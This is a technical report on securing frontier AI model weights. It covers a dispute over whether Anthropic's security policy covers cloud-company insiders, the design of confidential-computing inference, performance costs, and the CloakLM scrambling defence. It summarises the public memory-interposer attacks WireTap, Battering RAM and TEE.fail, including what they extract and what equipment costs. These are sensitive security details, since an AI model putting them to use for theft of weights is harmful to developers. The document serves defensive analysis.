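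In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (November 2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking this policy. He reasoned that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are corporations, so any espionage teams they had would count as "corporate espionage teams". The exception for about ten highly capable groups would not cover them, because they own the data centres and so would not need new kinds of attack. Claude is available in many of these companies' ordinary cloud regions, which suggests that its weights are in many ordinary data centres. Habryka argued that if a senior executive approved the theft, a competent team could get physical access to a server and extract the weights.

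The argument requires only that such a theft be possible, because the policy promises protection against a class of attackers whether or not they are likely to try. Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He also said that Anthropic's choice was not especially reckless, but he objected that the company was not doing what its policy promised.

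The evidence for where the weights were is stronger for Amazon and Google than for Microsoft, because of what Anthropic's documentation said about Foundry. Habryka's claim that a team could extract the weights also assumes that a cloud company's internal controls would not stop an executive who worked against them. That is plausible, but he gave no evidence about any particular company's controls.

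Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments without exception, but declined to discuss specific partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, said more directly that the scenario was out of scope. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies and pointed to a definition from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that seemed to support this reading. He also doubted that these companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft while AI was near its current level.

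The two replies are compatible. Anthropic could apply the same standard everywhere, as Clinton said, and that standard could still offer no protection against a determined executive at a cloud company, as Karnofsky said. A customer who read only Clinton's reply might well have expected more protection than the standard offered.

Habryka objected that hardly anyone would read "insider" so broadly. He estimated that the broad meaning would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers he had asked expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that the definition probably covered more people inside Anthropic than outside it, because few people at the partners had authorised access to the weights.

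The policy's footnote defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights", which could include any technician who can log in to the right server. Karnofsky had understood it to mean authorised access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used the other wording. On his reading, most of a cloud company's staff would not be sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic's promise would still cover theft by them. He guessed that they would find it quite difficult to get the weights out, but was not confident of this.

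Habryka's reading fits the document's wording better than Karnofsky's. The footnote follows the words "internal employees", and Anthropic justifies the exclusion in the change log by the small number of employees who could steal a model. Anthropic also required itself to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, so it would be odd to exempt the partner's whole staff there without saying so. Karnofsky's reading is still a normal one in the security profession, where an insider is often anyone with authorised access.

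Whether Anthropic broke its promise depends on whether a cloud company's staff could have extracted the weights, and neither side published evidence that would settle this. Habryka suggested that Anthropic name the large cloud companies as an exception, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky agreed to push for a clarification in the next version.

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it no longer sets fixed lists of controls for more capable future models. Instead, the policy describes what argument a developer should make about risk and which attackers that argument has to cover. For AI that could automate research, it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would not get significant help in causing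 a catastrophe. The policy would let developers under a credible shared safety regime stop treating one another as threats to their weights, which could matter a lot when one developer rents data centre capacity from another.

In August 2026 it was still unclear whether ASL-3 covered a cloud executive who ordered the theft of a tenant's model. Anthropic's Risk Report from that month, as ai.rud.is summarises it, lists corporate espionage among the threats that ASL-3 covers and sophisticated insiders among those it does not, and such an executive could fit either description.

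## How confidential computing protects weights in use

A developer can encrypt its weights in storage and on the network, but an accelerator needs them unencrypted to run the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for AI at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). Confidential computing therefore keeps the decrypted weights inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of the hardware that the machine's operator cannot read. The developer can check what software is running there before it provides the decryption key.

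Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular, co-wrote the June 2025 design paper, which describes how to build an AI service this way. The design is based on the assumption that an attacker may control every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE, including the server the TEE runs on.

### What the hardware provides

On a server's main processor, a TEE is usually a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that it generates and never reveals to software, so an administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. The hardware also turns off the debugging tools that normally let the operator watch a program run.

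Confidential computing also requires attestation, a signed report of which device and software are running. As each piece of software starts, the hardware computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The hardware then signs the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can check the signature and compare the hashes with the expected ones.

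Commercial services already use this combination, often to protect customers' prompts. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service where the customer's software checks an attestation report before it sends any data. To protect weights, the model owner checks the report instead.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developer first encrypts the finished weights and puts them in ordinary cloud storage. Typically it encrypts the weights with one key and encrypts that key with a second one, which never leaves a key service. The service has to handle only a few dozen bytes, even for a model of more than a terabyte. Encryption protects the weights only if no readable copy remains elsewhere. Training usually ends outside a TEE and leaves a readable copy, so the developer has to destroy that copy or run the last stages of training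 inside a TEE as well. A thief could also keep the encrypted file and hope to obtain the key later.

Next, a server starts a TEE containing a small program called a loader, which will decrypt the model and run it. The loader works with many models and contains nothing that belongs to the model owner, so the developer, the cloud company and customers can all inspect its code. They also need to know that the program on the server matches the code they inspected. The best way to check is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the code separately and gets an identical file.

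*Mind the Trust Gap* describes a private chat service that Biderman, Narayan and Ré built on Microsoft's confidential H100 servers. The virtual machines included closed-source code from Microsoft. The hardware could attest to that code, but the researchers couldn't inspect it, so they still had to trust Microsoft.

The processor and the accelerator then each produce an attestation report. According to NVIDIA, an H100 measures its firmware as it starts, opens an encrypted session with the driver inside the processor's TEE, and signs a report. A verification service compares the reports from both chips with a list of approved values. This check is reliable only if the chips measure their software correctly and nobody has obtained a manufacturer's signing key, which could be used to make a false report look genuine.

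The loader sends the reports to the key service, along with a temporary public key that the signed report authenticates. If the reports match the rules for releasing the weights' key, the service encrypts that key so that only this loader can decrypt it. Other programs on the server relay the encrypted key but can't read it. The developer has to write the release rules correctly and control who can change them.

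Finally, the loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE. With accelerators like the H100, it encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator, which decrypts them. The weights are then unencrypted in HBM, where the accelerator's access controls protect them. This protects the weights only if the loader never sends them anywhere else. Attestation proves which loader is running, but not that it is free of bugs.

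### Who holds the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the key service. The most convenient is with the cloud company that also runs the servers, since some cloud key services can already check attestation reports. But the cloud company then controls both the encrypted weights and the means of decrypting them. An intruder who took over the developer's administrator account could also change the rules for releasing the key and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE.

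The developer could instead run its own key service on a machine it controls, perhaps with a different cloud company. It would then have to build secure key storage and correct attestation checks itself, both of which are difficult. The strictest choice is to put the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would be lost when the machine shut down.

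Who holds the key matters for the dispute over Anthropic's safety policy in the previous section. If the cloud company held it, an executive who wanted a tenant's model might not need anyone to open a server. The executive would have to defeat the hardware's protections if the key were held by a service outside the company's control.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. This would help track where copies of a model are, because each new server has to request the key before it can load the weights. The log would miss workers that copy readable weights from a running worker, so the loader would have to forbid or record such copying. For especially dangerous models, the two companies suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. That would be hard to combine with software that adds workers whenever demand rises.

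### What can go wrong in the design

Some risks come from the components themselves. A processor or accelerator may have a flaw in its isolation, someone may tamper with hardware before delivery, or mathematicians may find a weakness in the encryption. A developer can't remove these risks alone, but it can install fixes quickly. For models that need the highest level of protection, RAND also recommends having a team search for unknown flaws.

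Developers can also add risks by leaving debugging on, giving the TEE more network access than it needs, or failing to secure the computers on which they build the loader. Bugs in the loader are especially dangerous because it has to read files and messages from an untrusted server.

After a developer replaces a flawed loader, the old version can still produce a genuine attestation report. If the key service still accepts the old loader's fingerprint, an intruder could restart that loader and exploit the flaw. The developer can prevent this by removing the old fingerprint from the approved list, a simple step that is easy to forget.

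The size of the weights creates another problem, because a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key. AES-GCM, a common cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 GB as a single message. Kimi K3's 1,560 GB of weights would therefore need at least 23 messages, and reusing certain values between them would weaken the encryption.

### What Anthropic has said about its own system

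Anthropic said in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, the announcement that accompanied the design paper, that it was working on a system for its own use. It called the work early and thought it too soon to predict specific designs or features. It did not claim that any part of the system was already serving Claude.

In this system, most of the serving software runs outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the rest of the software as a "virtual accelerator". It accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code. A key server releases the decryption keys only after the loader's virtual machine proves that it started with the approved software and that debugging is disabled.

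The hypervisor, which the cloud company controls, isolates the loader. Anthropic said the technology for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator was not yet well established. Until it was, Anthropic would rely on its computing providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. The planned system would therefore help protect the weights from an intruder in Anthropic's own serving software, but much less from a dishonest cloud company.

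Anthropic was also exploring key servers run by independent parties. For more capable models, it suggested that the loader might limit how much data could leave a server, or run the model only with a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens requests.

### From one accelerator to a rack

The design paper treats the accelerator as a single device and excludes the links between accelerators. NVIDIA has extended its protection to groups of accelerators over three generations of chips.

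| NVIDIA generation | Largest protected group | Encrypted links |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | One GPU, or eight in a special mode | Processor to GPU |
| Blackwell (HGX servers) | Eight GPUs | Processor to GPU, and NVLink between GPUs |
| Rubin (NVL72 rack) | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Every link within the rack, including NVLink |

NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper GPU, was the first GPU with confidential computing. NVIDIA later added a mode for servers with eight Hopper GPUs, called Protected PCIe after the link between the processor and the GPUs. Blackwell added encrypted NVLink in servers of up to eight GPUs, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

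The largest models can need more memory than eight GPUs provide. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight B200s, which had 1,464 GB of usable memory in total (183 GB each). Kimi K3's weights would not fit on that server, even without a KV cache. To serve the model, an operator would have to use Blackwell GPUs with more memory or connect a second server over a network that NVLink encryption does not cover.

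Rubin removes this limit for most models. NVIDIA describes the whole rack as one security domain that includes its GPUs, processors and interconnects. StorageReview calls it the first rack-scale system with confidential computing throughout, so the 72-GPU racks of the Blackwell generation lacked this rack-wide protection. Rubin is now in production, and Techedt's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and nine other companies as adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing. Amazon and Google are not on the list, but Google offers confidential virtual machines with H100s, so a company's absence from the list does not show that it lacks the technology.

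In October 2026 NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal. According to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), it lets frontier developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses. The developer operates and verifies the server, and NVIDIA says the infrastructure's owner stays outside the trust boundary. This fits the way large developers rent hardware better than a confidential virtual machine does, but the product is too new to have much of a track record.

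Companies have begun to use the earlier generations to protect both prompts and weights. NVIDIA announced that Apple is using Blackwell GPUs on Google Cloud to keep its users' requests private. Dell and SpaceXAI use them to protect model weights on customers' premises. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 18% of organisations had confidential computing in production and another 57% were piloting it. The survey covered organisations in general, so it gives little indication of how many frontier models run this way.

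### Chips from other companies

Some frontier developers run their models on several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, uses Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as well as NVIDIA's GPUs. When Anthropic announced its plans, it noted that some accelerators did not yet fully support confidential computing. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* argued that a developer's security is only as strong as the least secure chip and data centre it uses. This seems right for a model that runs on all of them, since a thief can choose which copy to target.

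An accelerator without its own TEE can still get some protection if the operator attaches it to the processor's TEE. The hardware might allow only the TEE to reach the accelerator, or the TEE might include the entire virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator. A TEE that includes the entire virtual machine also includes the operating system and any flaws in it.

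Amazon takes another approach, designing its Nitro servers so that its own operators cannot log in to a customer's machine. It repeats this guarantee in its terms of service, and the security company NCC Group has reviewed the design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders generally find it hard to verify such restrictions. A developer that relies on them is trusting Amazon's engineering and NCC Group's review, whereas an attestation report gives the developer evidence about the particular server requesting the key.

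### Models split across machines

Tensor parallelism can work under confidential computing if every accelerator in the group is inside the protected area. One unprotected accelerator would expose its share of the weights, and possibly more if it could read its neighbours' memory. On a Blackwell server, the accelerators attest along with the processor, and NVLink encryption protects the partial results that the accelerators exchange.

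Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption slowed these exchanges, reducing NVLink bandwidth by 10% to 18%, depending on the type of transfer, and making small writes between GPUs take about four times as long. The effect on a whole service depends on how much time the GPUs spend waiting for one another. Asad and Grunseid split the attention layers of MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model, between GPUs, and the loss in output rose from 9.0% with prompts of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with prompts of 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, they kept complete attention layers on each GPU and spread only the experts across GPUs, and the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range.

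Confidential computing therefore gives operators a reason to prefer expert parallelism. Expert parallelism leaves more copies of the attention layers in the system, but all are inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid ran these tests with some normal optimisations turned off and with short answers, so the trend is more informative than the exact losses.

Disaggregated serving is harder to protect because the prefill and decode groups each hold the full model. The key service has to check every machine in both groups, including any the operator adds at busy times.

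Confidential computing also disables the usual way of moving a KV cache between the groups, because network cards can't read or write GPU memory directly through RDMA. The data has to go from the first GPU to its processor, across the network to the second processor, and then to the second GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second on the encrypted link between a processor and a GPU. At that speed, the 2.7 GiB cache from the earlier contract example would take about 0.3 seconds to cross the link at each end, plus the time on the network. They did not test a complete disaggregated service, so the actual effect on performance is unknown.

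Losing direct access helps protect the weights because it closes one route from other machines into an accelerator's memory. A new standard called TDISP would restore direct transfers by letting a GPU and a network card join the same TEE, but Asad and Grunseid's equipment did not yet support it.

### What the protection costs in speed

Jain and colleagues cite a slowdown of 10% to 20% for confidential computing. Other published figures range from almost nothing to nearly 40%. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown below 7% for most typical queries. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) reports 4% to 8% on H100s. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger slowdown on a single H100 rented from Google Cloud.

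| Study | Hardware | Model and workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 2024 | Hopper GPUs | Various models, typical queries | Under 7% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Language models, various batch sizes | 4% to 8% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3 billion parameters, short prompts | 22% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 32 billion parameters, short prompts | 0.3% |
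| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, unmodified software | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | About 3% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0% to 7.5% |

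Software explains much of the variation. The processor constantly sends the GPU small pieces of work, and confidential computing adds about 12 microseconds to each one. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a decode step involved about 185 of these submissions, so the added time was

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds.

In one measurement, confidential computing added 2.28 milliseconds to a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without it, so output fell by a third. If a larger batch had made the unprotected step last 20 milliseconds, the same delay would have lengthened it by only about 11%.

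Engineers can reduce the delay by bundling many pieces of work into one submission. In a synthetic test with 181 submissions per step, bundling them all cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times. Confidential computing also causes a delay when the GPU sends each new token back to the processor. The GPU normally starts on the next token during this transfer, but under confidential computing standard software makes it wait. Moving the copying to a separate worker removes most of the wait. With these changes, Asad and Grunseid measured a typical performance loss of less than 1% for a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200.

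The performance loss from confidential computing also depends on how long the prompts and answers are. On eight B200s, the loss for MiniMax-M2.7 was 14.4% when answers were 256 tokens long but only 1.1% at 2,048 tokens. The GPUs exchange a great deal of encrypted data during prefill, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more tokens. A service that reads long documents and gives one-line answers would therefore lose more performance than one that writes code.

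Two of the H100 studies seem to disagree about large models. Biderman and colleagues found almost no slowdown for a model with 32 billion parameters, while Wang and colleagues found a larger slowdown for a 30-billion-parameter model than for a 7-billion one. This is probably because the 30-billion model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token. It does little computing in each step, so fixed delays take up a larger share of the time, as they do in a small model. Wang and colleagues did not trace the causes of the slowdown, so this explanation is not certain.

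Researchers also calculate percentages differently. Wang and colleagues reported throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divided the loss by the lower, protected throughput, while the table divides it by the normal throughput. Their method gives the extra capacity an operator would need to serve the same traffic. A service with 100 replicas would need about 118 with a 17.7% gap, or about 103 with a 3% loss. Each additional replica is another copy of the weights to protect.

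Several of these measurements come from organisations with an interest in the result. NVIDIA sells the hardware, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. But they published unfavourable as well as favourable results, and compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. They also warn that careless testing can overstate the loss, since an early run showed a 16% loss that fell to 2% after they restarted the server properly.

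Confidential computing probably reduces performance by a low single-digit percentage for a large model handling ordinary conversations on tuned Blackwell hardware. The 10% to 20% that Jain and colleagues cite is still a reasonable estimate for older chips or unadapted software. Starting a model also takes longer because of attestation, which took Biderman and colleagues two to six seconds. This happens once per session or server start and does not slow down each token.

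### Tying weights to approved hardware

In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose models run on someone else's machines. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as a way to enforce conditions that a contract can only state. The developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. Mistral had no such control when it gave customers the model that later leaked as Miqu.

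The exchange follows the same pattern as Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. A server asks a key broker for a random, single-use challenge. The processor, and the GPU if the developer requires it, include this challenge in their attestation reports so that nobody can reuse an old report. The broker checks that the signatures are valid, that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any certificates, and that the server is running the expected software. If every check passes, the broker encrypts the key so that only that server can decrypt it. Otherwise, it doesn't release the key.

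The developer can also withdraw access if conditions change. Withdrawing the key would not affect replicas that are already running, so this would work best if each server had to renew its permission regularly.

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate confidential servers with AMD and Intel processors, hosted by Microsoft and Google. The public demonstration, however, runs the broker and the protected workload as one ordinary program, with made-up attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 accompanying tests also use artificial certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPUs. Passing them confirms that the software follows the protocol, but a developer would still have to test the machines on which it planned to run its model.

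Even on real hardware, the broker can't distinguish a genuine report from one that an attacker signed with a key extracted from a chip. Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on confidential computing chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges that its standard does not solve this problem.

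## What confidential computing leaves exposed

In 2025, academic researchers broke the memory protection in Intel's and AMD's server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Confidential computing for AI depends on those processors, so the attacks also affect NVIDIA's accelerators. Even when the hardware works as designed, the weights are readable inside the accelerator, some machines may lack the protection, and the approved software may have flaws.

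### Attacks on a server's memory

A TEE on a server's main processor keeps its data in ordinary memory modules on the motherboard, and the processor encrypts what it stores there. Three attacks published in 2025 (WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail) used an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory. All three require physical access to the server.

WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used a device that only observed encrypted data. The researchers could work out the original data when it had few possible values (Intel, 2025). The attack could expose the attestation keys of Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects individual programs.

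Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. Their device also interfered with the traffic, which let them both read and change protected memory. The hardware cost under 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. Intel and AMD had issued software fixes for BadRAM, an earlier attack the same team had worked on, but those fixes did not stop Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Battering RAM affects all systems with DDR4, an older generation of server memory.

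TEE.fail extended WireTap to newer DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News (2025), it extracted keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including SEV-SNP with the added Ciphertext Hiding defence. Some were attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trustworthy.

| Attack | Guarantee that failed | Cost of equipment | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Secrecy of memory, including attestation keys | At most about $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 |
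| Battering RAM | Secrecy of memory and protection from tampering | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | Secrecy of memory, including attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5, and through them NVIDIA's confidential computing |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the first two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Earlier work had put it at around $170,000, so money is a much weaker barrier than people had assumed. The main remaining barrier is physical access to the server. A cloud company's technicians can get that most easily, and they are among the people a developer hopes to shut out by using confidential computing.

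An attestation key could be more useful to a weight thief than the contents of one server's memory, because the thief could use it to send a false report to the service that releases the weights' decryption key. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers could use extracted keys to run AI workloads without any TEE protection, which defeats NVIDIA's system even though the GPU itself is intact. NVIDIA's own signing key is built into each GPU during manufacturing, and NVIDIA says software, firmware and the host never have access to it.

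No theft of model weights by any of these methods is publicly known.

### How the chipmakers replied

Intel said its memory encryption was never meant to stop physical attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM, and pointed to a paper it had published in 2021. Against someone with physical access, the encryption gives limited secrecy and no protection from tampering or the reuse of old data. Intel therefore did not plan to add either attack to the public list of vulnerabilities.

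As a partial remedy for Battering RAM, Intel suggested using an optional mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors that checks whether anyone has altered the memory. But Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists both generations among those affected by the later TEE.fail attack. That attack observes memory without changing it, so the check probably would not detect it. Intel says in the announcement that the new research does not change its position.

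AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, it gives the same answer to researchers from KU Leuven, Birmingham and Lübeck, who had reported another attack that needs access to the motherboard.

AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a different attack from TEE.fail that also requires physical access and falls outside the threat model. AMD released fixes for it anyway in December 2025. That flaw was in firmware, which AMD can update. TEE.fail exploits the memory encryption, which is part of the processor, and software countermeasures would probably be expensive, so a full repair may have to wait for new hardware.

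*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from NVIDIA's threat model but includes "basic" ones. The white paper, published two months before TEE.fail became public, gives the example of an interposer on the PCIe link or on DDR memory, the kind of device the TEE.fail researchers used. However, it leaves host memory encryption to the processor's manufacturer, and Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope. A developer who read only NVIDIA's white paper could reasonably expect protection that the complete server doesn't provide.

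The vendors documented these exclusions in advance, but their threat models don't meet the needs of a developer with very valuable weights. RAND's two highest security levels call for a TEE with protection against physical attacks, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. Intel and AMD say their current processors do not offer that protection.

### Guarded buildings and approved machines

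If the processor can't resist someone who opens the server, the operator has to keep that person away from it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for keeping weights in buildings with the kind of protection governments use for secret intelligence, and for never leaving anyone alone with the hardware. This two-person rule makes it harder for one bribed technician to install a device. It would protect less against a cloud company whose managers ordered the theft, since they might control both technicians and the guards.

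Guarding a building is even harder when it belongs to a customer, as with the version of Gemini that runs on customers' premises. The model owner could at least require cameras or seals on the servers.

The developer also needs to know which building a server is in. Intel suggests that machine owners use certificates during attestation to show which machines they control. A key service could then refuse any server that isn't on a list of machines in guarded buildings, so a thief would have to reach one of those machines. If the service accepted any genuine processor of the right type, the safety of the weights might depend on the physical security of every such processor in the world.

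The list needs protection, and someone has to update it whenever a technician replaces a server. This is little work compared with rebuilding a data centre, so the list is probably one of the better measures available to a developer today.

### Accelerators that do not rely on the host processor

TEE.fail affects NVIDIA's system because, according to the SL5 draft, Blackwell GPUs rely on a TEE in the host processor to isolate their memory and verify code. The developer therefore has to trust two chips from different companies, and a flaw in either one could expose the weights.

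Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which only the accelerator can access the decryption key. The accelerator could generate the key itself or get it from a key service after sending its own attestation report. The host processor would pass encrypted data to the accelerator without being able to read it, so the programs on the host would not need a TEE.

Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, applies this idea to accelerators. According to the SL5 draft, the design means the owner doesn't have to trust the host processor. The accelerator controls access to its own memory, and its firmware can attest to the sequence of tasks it runs. If the design works as intended, tapping the host's memory modules would reveal only encrypted weights.

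This design would not protect against an attack on the accelerator itself, and it is still at the research stage. Developers can't add these features to chips they already own, and new security hardware takes years to develop. The SL5 draft advises developers to approach chipmakers while a new accelerator's architecture is still under discussion. AI companies that design their own chips, such as Google, have an advantage because they can set their own requirements.

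### Readable weights in accelerator memory

Confidential computing leaves the contents of HBM unencrypted. Jain and colleagues warn that someone who probed the hardware directly, or got around the firmware's access rules, might therefore get readable weights.

NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell, by Nertney and Mandakolathur, is consistent with this, although it doesn't address the question directly. It describes encryption on every path in and out of the GPU. The system changes one input to the encryption with each message, so identical data looks different each time it crosses the link. This avoids the kind of repetition that helped the WireTap researchers.

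The white paper describes access controls inside the GPU. Confidential mode turns off a debugging port and the performance counters, since these could reveal what the GPU is doing. The server's management controller can read only basic information about the GPU's health. The paper never explicitly says that the GPU encrypts the contents of HBM. It mentions keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", but this could refer to HBM or only to data moving in and out of it.

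Another NVIDIA product makes the second reading more likely. NVIDIA (2025) says in its August release notes that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, encrypts traffic to its external memory. HBM is inside the same package as the accelerator, so NVIDIA may have considered encryption less necessary there. If the B200 also encrypted its memory, NVIDIA would presumably say so. Jain and colleagues are therefore probably right about Hopper and Blackwell. The white paper doesn't cover Rubin, the newest generation.

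This exposure is less urgent than the attacks on host memory. None of the three attacks read HBM, which is harder to tap than a memory module on the motherboard because it sits inside the package. The SL5 draft proposes physical tamper protection for the parts of an accelerator where data is unencrypted, including both the computing cores and the memory.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

Jain and colleagues propose CloakLM, a software defence that makes a raw copy of accelerator memory harder to use. Serving software normally stores weights in long continuous blocks, roughly in the order of the model's layers. A thief can use that order to work out where each layer begins and how the pieces fit together. CloakLM leaves the weights readable but mixes up their arrangement.

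When the model starts, CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters the weights across memory in 2 MB pages. The serving software keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs normally. CloakLM can repeat the scattering while the model is in use, in case someone is observing the memory over a long period. It also fills spare capacity on the link between host and GPU with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data over that link.

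The researchers tested two published attacks. One copies GPU memory from outside the serving software, and the other records traffic between the host and the GPU. The researchers assumed that the attacker already knew the model's architecture and had a correct answer from the model to check results against.

| Measurement | Normal serving | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B weights in continuous memory | 91.4% | 2.4% |
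| Qwen3 14B weights in continuous memory | 95.6% | 1.6% |
| Largest model rebuilt from a memory copy in about eight hours | 11 GB | At most about 64 MB |
| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from link traffic | About 0.9 | About 0.5 |
| Time to copy 48 GB over the link | About 45 seconds | Over 8 minutes |

The classifier had only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

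The number of possible arrangements explains the result for memory copies. A model of 64 MB takes up 32 pages of 2 MB, which can be in

32! = 32 × 31 × 30 × … × 1 ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>35</sup>

different orders. An attacker who tried them one by one would never finish. In normal serving, most pages are already next to each other in the right order, so there are far fewer pieces to arrange.

CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of prefill or decode. Scattering the pages took 1.6 to 3 seconds, depending on the model and the number of GPUs. Repeating it every 1,000 to 1,500 steps made little difference to performance, but doing it more often slowed the service.

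The larger slowdown is at startup, because the extra traffic uses bandwidth needed to load the weights. The traffic added 9.1 seconds for a model with 8 billion parameters, 16.1 seconds for 14 billion and 35.5 seconds for 30 billion, or a little over one second per billion. At that rate, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take almost an hour longer to load. A real deployment would load many GPUs in parallel, so the delay should be much shorter, but it could still matter for a service that adds replicas when demand rises. An operator could turn off the extra traffic and keep the scrambling.

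Jain and colleagues aim for CloakLM to make rebuilding a stolen model take more effort than training an equivalent one. They don't claim that it makes theft impossible, and they accept that determined attackers may eventually find better methods. Their experiments don't show that CloakLM achieves their aim, because the attackers had only about eight hours, whereas training a frontier model takes months. The tests also used small models and simulated the recording of link traffic in software.

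CloakLM depends on the serving machine being trustworthy, so it does not protect against anyone who controls that machine's operating system, hypervisor or firmware, or who can read the map of the pages. It would therefore offer little protection from a dishonest cloud company that runs the hypervisor, which is the kind of attacker confidential computing is meant to guard against. The two methods could be used together. Confidential computing would restrict access to the memory, and CloakLM would make a raw copy less useful if that restriction failed.

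### One machine outside the scheme

Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most inference still ran without confidential computing. Even a developer that uses it may not use it everywhere. Suppose 95 of a model's 100 replicas are on protected machines and five are on older accelerators without the feature. A thief who can reach one of those five can get a full copy of the weights.

When one copy of a model is spread across several machines, how much an unprotected machine exposes depends on how the software splits the weights. In DeepSeek's published arrangement, for example, one unprotected GPU would expose all the attention layers and a few experts.

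Gaps can also occur within a single server. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that direct encrypted transfers between a processor and a GPU require support from both chips and any switch between them. On Hopper servers, which lack NVLink encryption, serving software that moves experts between GPUs might send readable weights over NVLink.

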